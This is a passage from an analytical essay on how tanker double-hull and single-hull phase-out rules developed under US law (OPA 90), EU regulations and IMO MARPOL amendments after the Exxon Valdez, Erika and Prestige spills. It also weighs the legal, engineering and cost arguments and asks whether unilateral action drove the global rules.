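|---|---|---|
| OPA 90 | American ports | 1 January 2000 |
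| 13G, 1992 version | Worldwide, except the United States | March 2001, or March 2006 with a concession |
| 13G, 2001 version | Worldwide, except the United States | March 2005 |
| Regulation 417/2002 | EU ports and EU-flagged ships | March 2005 |
| Regulation 1726/2003 | EU ports and EU-flagged ships | 21 October 2003 |
| 13G, December 2003 version | Worldwide, except the United States | 5 April 2005 |

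The last row shows that the IMO's rule change after the Prestige spill would not have retired that ship any sooner. The new rule could not come into force before April 2005, and the old rule would already have stopped the ship by then. The change did affect younger tankers.

The Commission had argued in 2000 that single-hull ships would leave the American trade for Europe's ports. The Prestige fits only part of this argument. It had been illegal in American ports for almost three years and was still legal nearly everywhere else, but Keeney told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that it was sailing neither to nor from an EU port. Even the strictest European port ban would therefore not have applied to its last voyage, and neither would European rules for EU-flagged ships, because it flew the flag of the Bahamas.

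European governments had three options for stopping a ship like this. They could get a stricter global rule that bound the Bahamas. They could persuade the countries at both ends of the voyage to close their ports, and the preamble of Regulation 1726/2003 mentions persuading the EU's neighbours to give up single-hull tankers. Or they could try to keep such ships out of the waters off their coasts, as France, Spain and Portugal did after the sinking, despite serious legal objections.

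Spain told the IMO in July 2003 that the Prestige accident would never have happened if delegates had accepted a paper it submitted to MEPC 45 in 2000. That claim depends on how soon the Spanish plan could have taken effect. The April 2001 amendments came into force in September 2002, and the drafts for MEPC 46 scheduled the first retirements of Category 1 ships for January 2003, six weeks after the Prestige sank.

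### A European law ahead of the global one

After the Prestige spill, the EU legislated before the IMO acted. On 6 December 2002, EU transport ministers called for a faster phase-out of single-hull tankers and for agreements to keep those carrying the heaviest oils out of EU ports. Spain banned such ships by decree within weeks. On 20 December, the Commission proposed amending Regulation 417/2002, mostly by restoring the phase-out dates it had asked for in 2000.

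The ban on heavy oil was new. Heavy fuel oil is cheap and unlikely to catch fire or explode, so it often travels in old tankers. It also does some of the worst damage when it spills, because it hardly evaporates or disperses. The Commission's figures suggest that heavy grades made up about a sixth of the 800 million tonnes of oil passing through EU ports each year.

The Commission expected no disruption to oil supplies. According to Intertanko, double-hull ships made up 51 per cent of the world tanker fleet at the end of 2002, up from 6 per cent in 1991. Shipyards had 600 more tankers on order. Congress had been much bolder in 1990, when it required double hulls although hardly any tankers had them.

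The Commission wanted the law in force by March 2003, but it also asked the member states to win similar measures at the IMO. The European Parliament (2003) added a sentence to the preamble that committed the Commission and the member states to work for a worldwide rule that year. The fifteen member states and the Commission submitted their plan to the IMO. Its Secretary-General, who had protested against regional rules, circulated the plan on 10 April 2003. MARPOL required six months' notice, so the committee could not adopt the plan at its July session, and the IMO's Council approved an extra session for December.

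On 22 July 2003 the European Union adopted *Regulation (EC) No 1726/2003*, which required Category 1 single-hull tankers to leave service between 2003 and 2005, and Categories 2 and 3 between 2003 and 2010. The original proposal would have let the small tankers in Category 3 run until 2015. The regulation also barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from entering or leaving EU ports and offshore terminals from the day it took effect, although those under 5,000 tonnes deadweight had until 2008.

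The law also had exceptions. A Category 2 or 3 ship with a double bottom or double sides could trade until it was 25 or until 2015, whichever came first. Until October 2005, governments could admit ice-strengthened ships with double bottoms that carried heavy oil in their central tanks, which mattered for winter trade in the Baltic. The European Parliament's *Double hull or equivalent design requirements for oil tankers* (2003) describes the phase-out as "as strict as current US rules". The European rules were stricter in two respects because, unlike OPA 90, they had a separate rule for heavy oil and did not exempt ships that unloaded at offshore terminals.

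### Old tankers on their way to America

Spain's ban soon sent a tanker towards the United States, the opposite direction from the one the Commission had worried about. An article of 8 January 2003 in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, included in the Senate Committee's hearing record, describes the Almudaina, a single-hull tanker of 131,391 tonnes deadweight with a spotless inspection record, built by a Spanish yard in 1993. It was due to deliver Mexican crude to Cartagena and La Coruña, but after the decree it took a charter from Gabon to Philadelphia instead.

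The operator, Elcano, said officially that the ban had not affected any of its ships. But sources told Lloyd's List that the Spanish voyage had fallen through because of the country's political climate, and one official said that charterers had sent virtually no single-hull tankers to Spain since the decree. The Almudaina was nine years old, so OPA 90 would not bar it for years. Spain's ban depended on the type of hull and the weight of the oil, regardless of the ship's age.

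Robert Cowen, chief operating officer of the New York tanker company Overseas Shipholding Group, brought the article to the hearing. He feared that the United States would become the "port of last resort". He said that in 2002 charterers had hired single-hull supertankers aged 25 or more for 56 voyages to the US Gulf coast, more than 40 per cent of such voyages worldwide on the spot market (the market for single voyages). One such voyage went to the EU and none to Japan or Korea. These ships could use the offshore exemption.

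Cowen had a commercial interest in stricter rules. Professional Mariner's *European response to Prestige disaster causing concern in U.S* reports that 28 of his company's 50 tankers had double hulls. For the largest ships, his figures still count against the Commission's forecast. In 2002 the United States was taking in old supertankers that buyers in Europe and Asia avoided.

Senator McCain saw no way for the United States to keep such ships away except by adopting the EU's rules, and Cowen agreed. The Commission had reasoned the same way about OPA 90 three years earlier.

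### Who wanted what at the IMO

MEPC 49 considered the fifteen states' plan in July 2003. Thirty-one delegations spoke, and the IMO record summarises their views, often without naming the speakers. Most delegations that spoke saw no great difficulty in retiring Category 1 ships by 2005 instead of 2007, and the committee agreed to the earlier date.

Categories 2 and 3 caused the main dispute. A group of experts had calculated that the European dates would take about 700 tankers out of service in 2010 alone. These ships totalled 67 million tonnes deadweight, roughly a fifth of the world's tanker capacity. Some delegations would not accept scrapping ships as young as 14, the age a tanker delivered in 1996 would reach in 2010. Japan proposed to spread out the retirements by retiring each single-hull ship at age 20 or in 2015, whichever came first. Supporters of the proposal pointed to the age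 of the ships in the worst recent spills, the Erika, the Prestige and the Nakhodka (a Russian tanker that broke up off Japan in 1997).

Several delegations also thought the European plan missed the real problem, because most of the recent accidents had involved structural failure around ballast tanks next to heated cargo tanks. Some opposed any change to a rule that had been in force for less than a year, and said the industry needed regulations that did not change every two years.

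The European delegations then offered to let flag states allow newer single-hull ships to trade until they were 25 or until 2015, whichever came first, if the ships passed the CAS and port states kept the right to refuse them. The working group did not reach agreement on this before the session ended on 18 July, and the EU's own regulation followed four days later.

When the committee met again on 1 December, the European law had been in force for six weeks. Japan now supported a faster phase-out in principle, along with a ban on carrying heavy oil in single hulls. It wanted the rules to make allowance for countries whose trade would be damaged by an immediate ban, and it wanted a result that all members could accept. The delegates dropped Japan's 20-year limit but could not agree on whether the limit should be 23 or 25 years for ships that their flag states allowed to keep operating.

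They also disagreed about which oils counted as heavy, according to the IMO record of that day. Some countries that exported dense crude oils wanted the ban to begin at 945 kilograms per cubic metre instead of 900. Most delegations wanted the ban to cover fuel oil with either a density above 900 or a viscosity above 180 square millimetres per second. A rule that required both would have left out the Nakhodka's cargo, which had a density of 959 but a viscosity of only 137, although its spill was one of those that had prompted the ban.

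Russia wanted to exempt small tankers on domestic voyages. The Bahamas and Panama, both with large registers, objected to the wider use of the CAS. The Bahamas said the scheme had been designed as a "once in a lifetime" survey and was turning into a periodic one, and Panama doubted there were enough qualified surveyors. They wanted the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee to look at the scheme first, but the MEPC went ahead without that review.

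Some delegations opposed any exemptions. They argued that a global problem needed a global solution, and that a rule with regional or domestic exceptions would work only in parts of the world. They did not think letting port states refuse the exempted ships was a proper remedy.

A working group met on 2 and 3 December and found a compromise on heavy oil. On 4 December the committee adopted the revised 13G and a new Regulation 13H by consensus, as the IMO (2003) record reports. The text of IMO's *Resolution MEPC.111(50)* (2003) shows how the exemptions match the objections:

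| Objection | What the amendments allow |
|---|---|
| Too many Category 2 and 3 ships would retire in 2010, some of them very young | Flag states may let them trade until they are 25 or until 2015, whichever comes first, if they pass the CAS |
| Several Latin American countries export heavy crude | Single-hull ships of 5,000 tonnes deadweight or more may carry crude between 900 and 945 kg/m³ until they are 25, if they pass the CAS |
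| Small tankers carrying heavy oil need more time | They have until 2008, and with their flag state's permission until they are 25 |
| Some countries rely on single-hull ships for domestic trade | Flag states may exempt ships that sail only in the waters of one country, if that country agrees |

Ships with double bottoms or double sides were also exempt until age 25, with no final calendar date. Port states gained the right to turn away most of the exempted ships, but not those in domestic trade.

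The most important exemption, for Categories 2 and 3, almost exactly matched what the European delegations had offered in July, and it made the 2010 deadline much weaker. Under the 2001 rules, a Category 2 tanker delivered in 1992 could trade until 2015. The 2003 rules moved that date to 2010, but the tanker could still trade until 2015 with its flag state's consent and a satisfactory survey. So for the newest single-hull ships, the earlier date depended on flag states withholding consent or port states closing their ports to them.

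The United States had said that 13H did not appear to conflict with American law and that it could consider joining it, on conditions. It asked the committee to keep 13H separate from 13G, leave out any reference to 13F and 13G, and let states accept each regulation on its own. The final resolution puts 13H in its own annex and lets parties consider each annex separately, but 13H still refers to 13F and 13G. The United States reserved its position on all the amendments.

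With support from Singapore and Panama, the American delegation got the committee to agree that the right to refuse ships under 13H did not limit a government's right to set other conditions of entry consistent with international law. But the Russian delegation said that until the amendments came into force on 5 April 2005, no party could refuse a ship entry for reasons outside the existing MARPOL rules. The EU had been refusing ships for such reasons since October. If port states have the wide power over entry that Ringbom describes, the Russian argument fails, because that power does not come from MARPOL.

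Japan accepted 13H "in the spirit of compromise" but disliked the exemption for domestic trade. A country could use single-hull tankers along its own coast, but ships sailing from there to a neighbouring country would need double hulls.

### The exemptions Europe gave up

In 2004 the EU amended Regulation 417/2002 in light of the IMO's decisions but did not adopt the exemptions for heavy oil (European Commission, 2004). Italy, which held the EU presidency, had pledged at the December session on behalf of the member states that they would not use them.

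The pledge was only political, and EU law did not fully enforce it. Regulation 1726/2003 barred single-hull tankers carrying heavy oil from EU ports, whatever flag they flew. But a ship flying a member state's flag could still use the exemptions in 13H if it stayed away from those ports. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 457/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007) closed this gap from 20 May 2007 by forbidding any tanker carrying heavy oil to fly a member state's flag unless it had a double hull.

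The EU rule put the burden on Europe's own shipowners. A single-hull tanker registered in Greece or Malta could no longer carry heavy crude between two ports outside the EU, while a similar ship registered in Panama could continue until it was 25 years old if Panama and the ports at both ends allowed it.

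## The case for leaving ship standards to the IMO

IMO Secretary-General William O'Neil publicly protested when the EU's tanker law took effect in October 2003. He said he was aware of the reasons for it, but its "unilateral character" disturbed him, according to Marine Link's *EU Regulation on Single-Hull Oil Tankers Sparks Concern* (2003). He argued that because ships trade worldwide, governments should agree on safety and pollution standards together and apply them everywhere.

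The main international shipowners' associations took the same view. They also claimed that some coastal states had broken the law of the sea, and that a hurried phase-out would leave the world short of tankers. Some engineers and tanker companies added that Congress had made a technical choice it was not competent to make.

### One industry, one set of rules

O'Neil complained that the EU had bypassed an organisation that had already dealt with one spill and was about to deal with another. After the Erika sank, the IMO had brought forward its phase-out dates, and everyone involved, including the EU's members, had welcomed the result. After the Prestige sank, IMO members had agreed to a "fast-track" timetable, with an extra committee session in December 2003 to consider a plan that EU governments themselves had submitted.

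The first complaint was out of date because the Prestige had sunk while trading legally under the 2001 dates. That gave governments that had been satisfied with those dates a reason to change their minds.

The second complaint is harder to dismiss. The IMO had arranged an extra session to consider the European plan, but the EU's law came into force six weeks before that session. European governments could reply that the IMO amendments adopted in December 2003 would not take effect until April 2005, while the European law began retiring old ships almost eighteen months earlier. But if the EU had started its law in January 2004, it would have kept most of that lead and known what the IMO had agreed before fixing its own text. Instead, it had to amend the law in 2004 in light of the IMO's decisions.

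IMO officials had made a broader argument in 2000, when the Commission first proposed its ban. In *European Commission sets the stage for tighter control of oil tankers*, an article on the environmental news site edie, a spokesperson said that the last thing anyone needed was "a proliferation of national and regional regulations" and predicted that the single-hull ships would go to Africa or Asia. The spokesperson also recalled that the Europeans had been "very opposed" to the American rules a decade earlier.

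The worry about displacement is justified as long as a ban stays regional. But the IMO's own 2003 rules have a milder form of the same weakness, because the single-hull tankers they exempted would go wherever ports still accepted them.

Defenders of the IMO also thought the problem was enforcement. The spokesperson blamed the Erika's loss on inspections that had missed the ship's defects, and said that inspections were multiplying but many were cursory. Tormod Rafgard of Intertanko, the tanker owners' association, had told Oil & Gas Journal in 1992 that there were already enough rules and that accidents came from a lack of compliance with them. Even the European Commission had once agreed, in a report that found the international standards largely adequate and blamed shipping's high accident risk on lax application (Knott, 1993, *Tanker Industry Progressing in Clearing Up Operations*). Human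 error accounted for almost 60 per cent of major insurance claims. Gerhard Kurz, who ran Mobil's shipping company, told Knott that he would choose a well-maintained old ship with a good crew over a brand new tanker with a bad one, whatever its design.

If that is right, a stricter hull rule addresses the wrong problem. But the package the Commission proposed after the Erika sank also dealt with inspections. It included a ban on ships over 15 years old that port inspectors had detained more than twice in two years, checks on the ballast tanks of older ships, and the suspension of negligent classification societies.

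Rules about age and hull type are also practical, because a port official can check both from a ship's papers but can easily miss corrosion deep inside a ballast tank. If inspections were as superficial as the IMO's spokesperson said, an age limit was a crude but reliable substitute.

### Ordering ships out of the 200-mile zone

After the Prestige sank, France, Spain and Portugal went beyond closing their ports and declared zones reaching 200 miles from their coasts closed to tankers carrying heavy oil. By mid-December 2002, Spain had expelled six single-hull ships more than 15 years old in two weeks, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EU proposals on single-hull tankers offend shipowners and environmentalists* (2002). EU transport ministers invited other member states to restrict such ships too.

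The Round Table, a group of four international shipping associations that includes Intertanko, called the expulsions "blatantly illegal". In a statement reprinted in Marine Link's *Industry Organizations Condemns Unilateral Action* (2002), it urged Malta and the Bahamas, the two countries directly affected so far, to go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The associations warned of the precedent, pointing out that the convention that protects merchant ships also covers defence and fishing, and asked if coastal states would treat it so lightly if defence were at stake. They also sent a letter of protest to Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the prime minister of Denmark, which held the EU presidency.

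The text of UNCLOS favours the shipowners on this point. Article 58 gives ships of every country freedom of navigation in the exclusive economic zone. Under Article 211(5), a coastal state's pollution laws there must follow the international rules, and a 16-year-old single-hull tanker with valid certificates broke none of them. Article 220 lets the coastal state act against a ship that has violated those rules, but the state may detain the ship only on clear evidence of a discharge that causes or threatens major damage. The article does not let the state order a sound ship out of the zone because of its construction.

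The best legal argument for Spain and France is Article 221, which preserves the right of coastal states to act beyond their territorial sea when a maritime casualty threatens them with serious pollution. The article covered the Prestige once its hull had split, but it is much harder to apply to a tanker that has had no accident and poses only a statistical danger. Governments could also cite their general duty to protect the marine environment, but Article 194(4) requires them to do this without unjustifiably interfering with other states' activities.

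A port-entry condition does not have this problem, because the treaty does not guarantee entry to ports. The government must still avoid discrimination, and Spain's port ban at least applied equally to all flags.

The Round Table condemned both measures as unilateral, and Intertanko called the Spanish law "ill-conceived", saying several of its provisions potentially conflicted with international law. But the legal objection to expelling passing ships does not apply to closing ports. Spain's shipowners' association found the Spanish measures generally "reasonable and appropriate", though hard to extend internationally. Greenpeace thought the EU's proposals were too lax.

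A port ban was lawful but would not have stopped the Prestige's last voyage, because the ship was in transit. An exclusion zone might have stopped it, but was probably unlawful. A government that wants a stricter hull standard for ships in transit therefore needs the IMO.

### Would there be enough tankers?

The shipowners also objected that Europe's timetable would retire tankers faster than shipyards could replace them. The Round Table said that in setting its 2001 dates, the IMO had taken account of the demand for oil, the capacity of building and recycling yards, and the need to avoid a "tonnage supply crisis". It accused politicians of relying on "blind faith", but its statement did not estimate the size of the shortage it feared.

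The Commission had answered this in 2000, saying that the main shipbuilding associations recognised there would be enough capacity, for the foreseeable future, to build the double-hull tankers its proposal would require. A committee of the American National Research Council had reached a similar conclusion in 1998, judging shipyard capacity "more than adequate" to meet world demand for double-hull tankers. The committee thought the difficulty was that freight rates at the time were too low to cover the cost of building and running such ships. It expected rates to rise as the fleet changed over, and investors to supply the money once they did.

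Tanker companies had also spent much of the 1990s complaining that there were too many tankers. Kurz told Knott in 1993 that owners would soon have added 120 very large crude carriers in five years, equal to a quarter of the existing fleet of that type, and had scrapped fewer than 50. He called the surplus the root cause of the industry's economic troubles. The National Research Council added that owners would scrap many tankers before the legal deadline if they kept to their past habits.

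The supply argument was strongest for 2010, when the European dates would have retired about 700 tankers at once. This concern led the IMO's delegates to let many of those ships trade for longer. The EU kept its own date for plain single hulls, so it must have thought Europe could manage without them.

The National Research Council worried more about ships that carry oil between American ports. The Jones Act requires these ships to be American-built, American-owned and American-crewed, which makes them far more expensive than foreign ones. Owners would have to retire them before the end of their useful lives, and demand was too uncertain to justify new ones. The committee feared that the north-eastern states might run short of fuel if a severe winter coincided with a breakdown at a pipeline or refinery. Eight years after Congress passed OPA 90, the committee said the question was "in urgent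 need of further review". Congress may have done some harm here by acting in haste, or at least it had left an important consequence unexamined.

### One design written into law

Bill Gray, president of the Skaarup Oil Corporation in Connecticut, was among the harshest critics of the American double-hull rule. He told a meeting of tanker owners and operators that everyone knows what a double-hull tanker looks like, including the "535 naval architects in the U.S. Congress" who voted for it. He preferred the mid-deck tanker. He said the oil above the middle deck was safe from any credible accident short of an air strike, and "physics" protected the oil below it, because the sea pressed harder on the hull from outside than the oil did from inside.

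Intertanko promoted another design that used the same principle, a single-hull ship in which the pressure of the sea would push oil from a damaged tank through pipes and valves into empty "rescue tanks". After trials with the classification society Lloyd's Register, Intertanko claimed that this ship could spill up to 75 per cent less than a double hull in a violent accident, and almost six times less on average across accidents of low, medium and high energy. Philip Embiricos, who chaired Intertanko's technical committee, warned in Oil & Gas Journal's *Intertanko Promotes New Tanker Design* (1991) that insisting on double hulls would mean a "technological freeze". He represented owners who did not want to pay for double hulls, and the figures came from tests by the design's promoters.

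The rival designs also had some engineering support. In 1991 the National Research Council compared 17 tanker designs and found that none was best in every kind of accident, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC*. *Oil Spill Reduction and Costs of Ship Design Regulation* (Hopkins 1992), which draws on the same study, notes that the alternatives differed markedly in their effects on the cost of shipping oil and the risk of spills. Congress had chosen the double hull before the study was ready, but the study also put the double hull among the best designs for its cost.

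The pressure argument for the mid-deck tanker describes a ship lying still, but oil can also escape while the ship is striking the bottom. In early 1992, model tests at a US Navy research centre in Maryland cast doubt on earlier assumptions about how much would leak on first impact, Joseph Angelo of the Coast Guard told Maritime Reporter (*Mid-Deck Design in Doubt, After Tests at Navy Research Center*, 1992). Two New Jersey congressmen, Robert Torricelli and Dean Gallo, and 37 other members signed a letter telling the Coast Guard not to accept the mid-deck tanker as the equal of a double hull. Politicians were by then campaigning on one side of an open engineering question, although the new evidence supported them.

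### How the IMO judges other designs

The IMO's Regulation 13F allowed designs other than the double hull and the mid-deck tanker. In 1995 the IMO adopted a method for judging these alternatives, which it updated in its *Revised Interim Guidelines for the Approval of Alternative Methods of Design* (2003). The designer calculates what would happen in every combination of damaged compartments, using statistics from past accidents to estimate how likely each combination is. Groundings count for 60 per cent of the result and collisions for 40.

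The calculation gives three numbers, which the designer compares with those for a reference double hull of the same capacity:

$$E = 0.5\,\frac{P_0}{P_{0R}} + 0.4\,\frac{0.01 + O_{MR}}{0.01 + O_M} + 0.1\,\frac{0.025 + O_{ER}}{0.025 + O_E} \ge 1.0$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability that no oil escapes in an accident, $O_M$ is the average share of the cargo lost, and $O_E$ is the average share lost in the worst tenth of cases. The letter $R$ marks the reference ship. A design passes if $E$ is at least 1.0.

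Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference ship spills nothing in 80 per cent of accidents and loses an average of 1.5 per cent of its cargo per accident, rising to 10 per cent in the worst tenth of accidents. A rival design halves both losses but avoids a spill in only 40 per cent of accidents. It scores 0.25 + 0.57 + 0.17, or 0.99, just short of the 1 needed to pass. Half the weight in the score is for avoiding any spill, the measure the United States had wanted the IMO to count in 1992.

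The guidelines are strict with designs that rely on water pressure. They assume that any holed tank resting on the bottom plating loses at least 1 per cent of its contents to waves, currents and the initial impact, unless the designer can prove otherwise. Such a ship therefore counts as spilling some oil in almost every grounding that opens a cargo tank. If the design still passes, the ship's government submits it with a risk analysis to the Marine Environment Protection Committee, which must approve the concept before a yard can build it.

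The index has its own weaknesses. Rawson, Crake and Brown (1998), in *Assessing the Environmental Performance of Tankers in Accidental Grounding and Collision*, criticised the regulatory methods of the time for ignoring differences in ships' structures, which meant that a strong hull and a weak one of the same dimensions got the same score. The accident statistics also came from only about 60 cases, most involving single hulls.

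Even so, the IMO's approach seems better than that of Congress, which allowed no alternative to the double hull for ships of 5,000 gross tons and over. Mukkadayil Paily John, a marine engineer and surveyor for the Indian government, argues in his master's dissertation, *Tanker accidents* (2001), that the tough American position froze the development of alternatives. This is plausible, because the United States consumed about a quarter of the world's oil and a mid-deck tanker could not have unloaded in its ports.

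But owners had other reasons to choose double hulls. Most of the framing sits between the hulls, so the cargo tanks have smooth walls. Almost all the operators surveyed by the National Research Council said they could unload and clean these tanks faster.

### Double hulls that met the rules and still performed badly

In 1998 the National Research Council reported that some of the new double-hull tankers were much worse than others. The difference was in how their cargo space was divided. Some tankers have a lengthwise bulkhead, a steel wall running from bow to stern and separating port and starboard tanks. Others have a single tank across the full width of the ship. The second design saves money on smaller tankers, and about 60 per cent of double hulls under 160,000 tonnes deadweight used it for at least part of their cargo.

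The ships without lengthwise bulkheads had about twice the average outflow of the subdivided ones. This is because oil from the whole width of an undivided ship can run out if a collision breaks through both hulls, whereas a central wall holds back the oil on the far side. In groundings, the two arrangements performed about equally. In the most severe accidents, the undivided ships lost even more oil than single-hull tankers of similar size, according to *Design, Construction, Operation, and Maintenance of Double-Hull Vessels*, the technical chapter of the same National Academies Press report.

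The undivided ships could also become unstable in port. A double bottom raises the cargo and so the ship's centre of gravity. When the ship leans, liquid in a partly filled tank runs to the lower side, and more weight shifts in a wider tank. According to the committee's summary, four of nineteen designs could become unstable while loading or unloading, though the technical chapter gives four of fifteen. In the worst loading case, none of the four would capsize; three would lean by less than 8 degrees and the fourth by up to 15. Crews could prevent this by watching the levels in certain tanks, but several ships had already become unstable at terminals in the United States and elsewhere.

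All of these ships met the American rules, the IMO's rules and those of the major classification societies. Yet only nine of the fifteen double hulls in the study scored above 1.0 on the IMO's index, the score a new kind of tanker had to reach to win approval. An ordinary double hull could score lower because it didn't need this approval.

Critics of unilateral action could blame Congress for rushing. Congress had required double hulls without addressing how builders should divide the tanks inside them, and the Coast Guard had not filled the gap. The committee was concerned that the United States had taken the lead in requiring double hulls but not in writing the technical guidelines to go with them. By then the IMO had drafted a rule to make new tankers stable by design, which it planned to adopt in September 1997, and had issued advice for existing ships. It was also drafting new rules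 on oil outflow.

But the IMO's slower procedure did not catch the flaw in time either. Its members negotiated Regulation 13F for more than a year, with a technical study and a working group, and the result still let yards build the same undivided ships. The committee traced the problem to older national and international guidelines, which regulators had written for single hulls and which did not suit double hulls. It wanted regulators to set a minimum outflow performance, test every new double hull against it, and let builders choose the arrangement. A deep double bottom near the bow and narrower side tanks near the stern, for example, might protect better than a gap of uniform width. The committee thought such a test would have exposed many of the poor designs in advance.

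The double-hull design also creates problems of its own. The space between the hulls is narrow and hard to ventilate, and oil that leaks into it through cracks gives off explosive vapour. Some owners of double-hull tankers aged 15 to 20 reported serious corrosion in this space, which was part of the reason a number of the ships were scrapped. Ships built after 1990 had shown no significant structural problems, but most were less than five years old when the committee surveyed their owners.

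### Whether the second hull was worth its cost

Double hulls were expensive when Congress first required them. Maritime Reporter (1992) estimated that they added 20 to 25 per cent to the price of a new ship in 1990–91, and that this might fall to 10 per cent by 1996. The National Research Council later estimated that they added 9 to 17 per cent to the price and 5 to 13 per cent to operation and maintenance costs. Replacing the world's 3,000 or so single-hull tankers with double hulls, and running them for 20 years, would cost about $30 billion more than doing the same with single hulls.

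A second hull adds about 10 cents per barrel of oil carried, which raises transport costs by a tenth. Transport makes up only 5 to 10 per cent of the delivered cost of oil, so the second hull raises the final cost by between 0.5 and 1 per cent, an increase few buyers would notice. Whether it is worth the cost to society depends on how much oil it keeps out of the sea and how much harm that oil would have done.

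In *The Economics of Double-Hulled Tankers*, Brown and Savage (1996) weighed the benefits of preventing spills in American waters against the extra costs of building and running double-hulled ships. In what they considered the most probable case, the benefits were only 20 per cent of the costs. Even when they assumed that double hulls would prevent every drop spilled in collisions and groundings, and that each gallon would otherwise have done as much damage as a gallon from the Exxon Valdez, the benefits came to less than half the costs.

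The evidence that double hulls reduce spills is much better. The National Research Council projected that a full switch to double hulls would prevent four of every five spills from collisions and groundings and cut the volume spilled in these accidents by two thirds. Collisions and groundings had accounted for about 70 per cent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges over the previous 15 years, so the total volume spilled would fall by a little under half.

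Later accident data support part of the projection. Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, analysed US Coast Guard pollution records for individual accidents between 2001 and 2008. They used tobit regression, a method for data with many values at a limit, such as zero for accidents that spill no oil. On average, a double hull reduced the size of a spill by 62 per cent in tanker accidents, close to the committee's two thirds, and by 20 per cent in tank barge accidents.

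These findings do not refute Brown and Savage, who had already tested the case in which double hulls stop all such spills. Overturning their result would require showing that the hulls cost much less than they assumed, or that spilled oil does far more harm. Even if their result stands, it is an objection to double hulls in general. The IMO debated the question longer and more carefully than Congress had, and reached much the same answer, making double hulls the normal standard for most of the world's new tankers.

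## Did national action cause the global rule?

The IMO adopted much the same rule as Congress, but it might have done so anyway. The National Research Council's 1998 review called OPA 90 "a catalyst for international action" and described regulations 13F and 13G as the result. Eric Martin, news editor of the shipping newspaper TradeWinds, makes the weaker claim that Washington "did not wait for the IMO" and that this helped push the world's fleet towards double hulls. Both rely on the order of events, and neither considers what governments would have done if Congress had passed a weaker law.

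### Timing and closeness

| Spill | Step taken outside the IMO | IMO adoption | Full months, spill to step | Full months, step to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exxon Valdez, March 1989 | Bush signs OPA 90, August 1990 | March 1992 | 16 | 18 |
| Erika, December 1999 | Commission proposes a port ban, March 2000 | April 2001 | 3 | 13 |
| Prestige, November 2002 | Commission proposes faster dates, December 2002 | December 2003 | 1 | 11 |

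These intervals are short for the IMO. According to the IMO record of July 2003, MARPOL's annex on sewage was about to come into force 29 years after its adoption, and only after the committee had relaxed some of its requirements. The comparison exaggerates the speed of the tanker rules, though, because governments had to ratify the sewage annex one by one, while the tanker amendments took effect through tacit acceptance.

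The last column also mixes a signed law with two proposals. The EU adopted its first tanker regulation almost ten months after the IMO acted, and its second only four months before the IMO acted again.

A bigger problem is that in both European cases the spill and the proposal were so close together that the dates would have been almost the same if the IMO had reacted only to the spill. The American case is more useful because more than sixteen months passed between the Exxon Valdez spill and the signing of OPA 90. The United States proposal that led to 13F reached the committee three months after the signing. This is the best evidence from timing that the law mattered and not just the spill, though the Coast Guard could have made the same proposal if Congress had only ordered a study.

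The other evidence for causation is how close the IMO's dates came to the ones the EU wanted. These are the final dates for tankers with plain single hulls:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO rule of 1992 | 2007, in some cases 2012 | 2026 | None |
| Commission proposal of 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2015 |
| IMO rule of 2001 | 2007 | 2015 | 2015 |
| EU regulation of 2003 | 2005 | 2010 | 2010 |
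| IMO rule of 2003 | 2005 | 2010, or 2015 if the flag state agrees | 2010, or 2015 if the flag state agrees |

In 2001 the IMO made the final date for Category 1 tankers five years earlier, when the Commission had asked for seven, and the date for Category 2 eleven years earlier, when the Commission had asked for sixteen. Ringbom says the IMO incorporated the EU's requirements "subject to some minor compromises". The five-year gap for Category 2 seems more than minor, but the IMO had moved most of the way towards the Commission's position. It moved much less towards the American position in 1992. The double-hull widths matched, but the IMO's rule let single hulls trade into the 2020s, while ordinary American ports allowed them only until 2010.

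Records from 2003 also show that the EU shaped the text. Italy, speaking for the fifteen EU members, told the July session that the working group's draft had developed from their proposal, and the committee made that draft the "basic document" for December. It is harder to say whether the EU's influence came from its pending law or from having fifteen votes and a finished draft.

The threat of a regional ban probably mattered less in 2001 than the EU's claim of victory implies. MARPOL requires six months' notice, so the two timetables that MEPC 46 chose between must have been circulated by late October 2000. EU ministers made their threat around the end of that year. It could have affected the choice between the timetables, but a faster timetable had already been proposed. The Commission's proposal, which was seven months old by October, may have had more influence.

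### Other explanations

The spills themselves may have prompted both the national and the global rules. Burman (1993) writes in *Marine Oil Spills* that catastrophic spills forced both the United States and the international community to act "time and again". John attributes the IMO's double-hull rules to "worldwide political pressure" after the Exxon Valdez. In 1967 the Torrey Canyon ran aground on its way into the English Channel and spilled 95,000 tons of crude, which reached British and French shores. John writes that this spill was mainly responsible for MARPOL and three other conventions, on liability, compensation and the right of coastal states to intervene.

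Other bad spills did not have the same effect. The Aegean Sea, the Braer and the Nakhodka all spilled oil between 1992 and 1997, but the IMO did not change its 1992 phase-out dates until after the Erika sank. European ministers did not threaten a ban after the Aegean Sea and the Braer. This is weak evidence that spills alone were not enough and that unilateral pressure mattered. The 1992 dates were new when the Braer ran aground, so governments had a reason to leave them alone. The Braer also did less visible damage than the size of its cargo suggested. It carried nearly 25 million gallons, more than twice what the Exxon Valdez spilled, but Burman reports that storms dispersed the light crude and that Shetland escaped the tar balls and thick "mousse" that had plagued Alaska.

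Spills were becoming less common. John cites industry figures showing an average of 24.1 a year in the 1970s, 8.8 in the 1980s and 7.3 in the 1990s. Governments tightened the rules during this decline, so an increase in spills cannot be the reason.

Some of the concessions also cost shipowners little, and European pressure succeeded most clearly on these. Most delegations readily accepted the earlier date for Category 1 ships, which were close to scrapping anyway, but the EU had to accept exemptions for the younger ships.

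Liability is a rival explanation that is harder for defenders of the double-hull requirement to dismiss. Jin (1999) notes that by 1998 at least 21 American coastal states imposed unlimited liability for spills under their own laws, so owners had to assume that a spill in American waters could cost them an unlimited amount, whatever the cap in federal law. Charterers were also putting pressure on owners. The National Research Council lists Vela of Saudi Arabia, Statoil, Norsk Hydro and the government of Kuwait among those that demanded high survey ratings from ships over 20 years old. Japan accepted ships over 15 years old only after careful vetting, and Finland gave a rebate on port charges to ships with double bottoms, double sides or double hulls.

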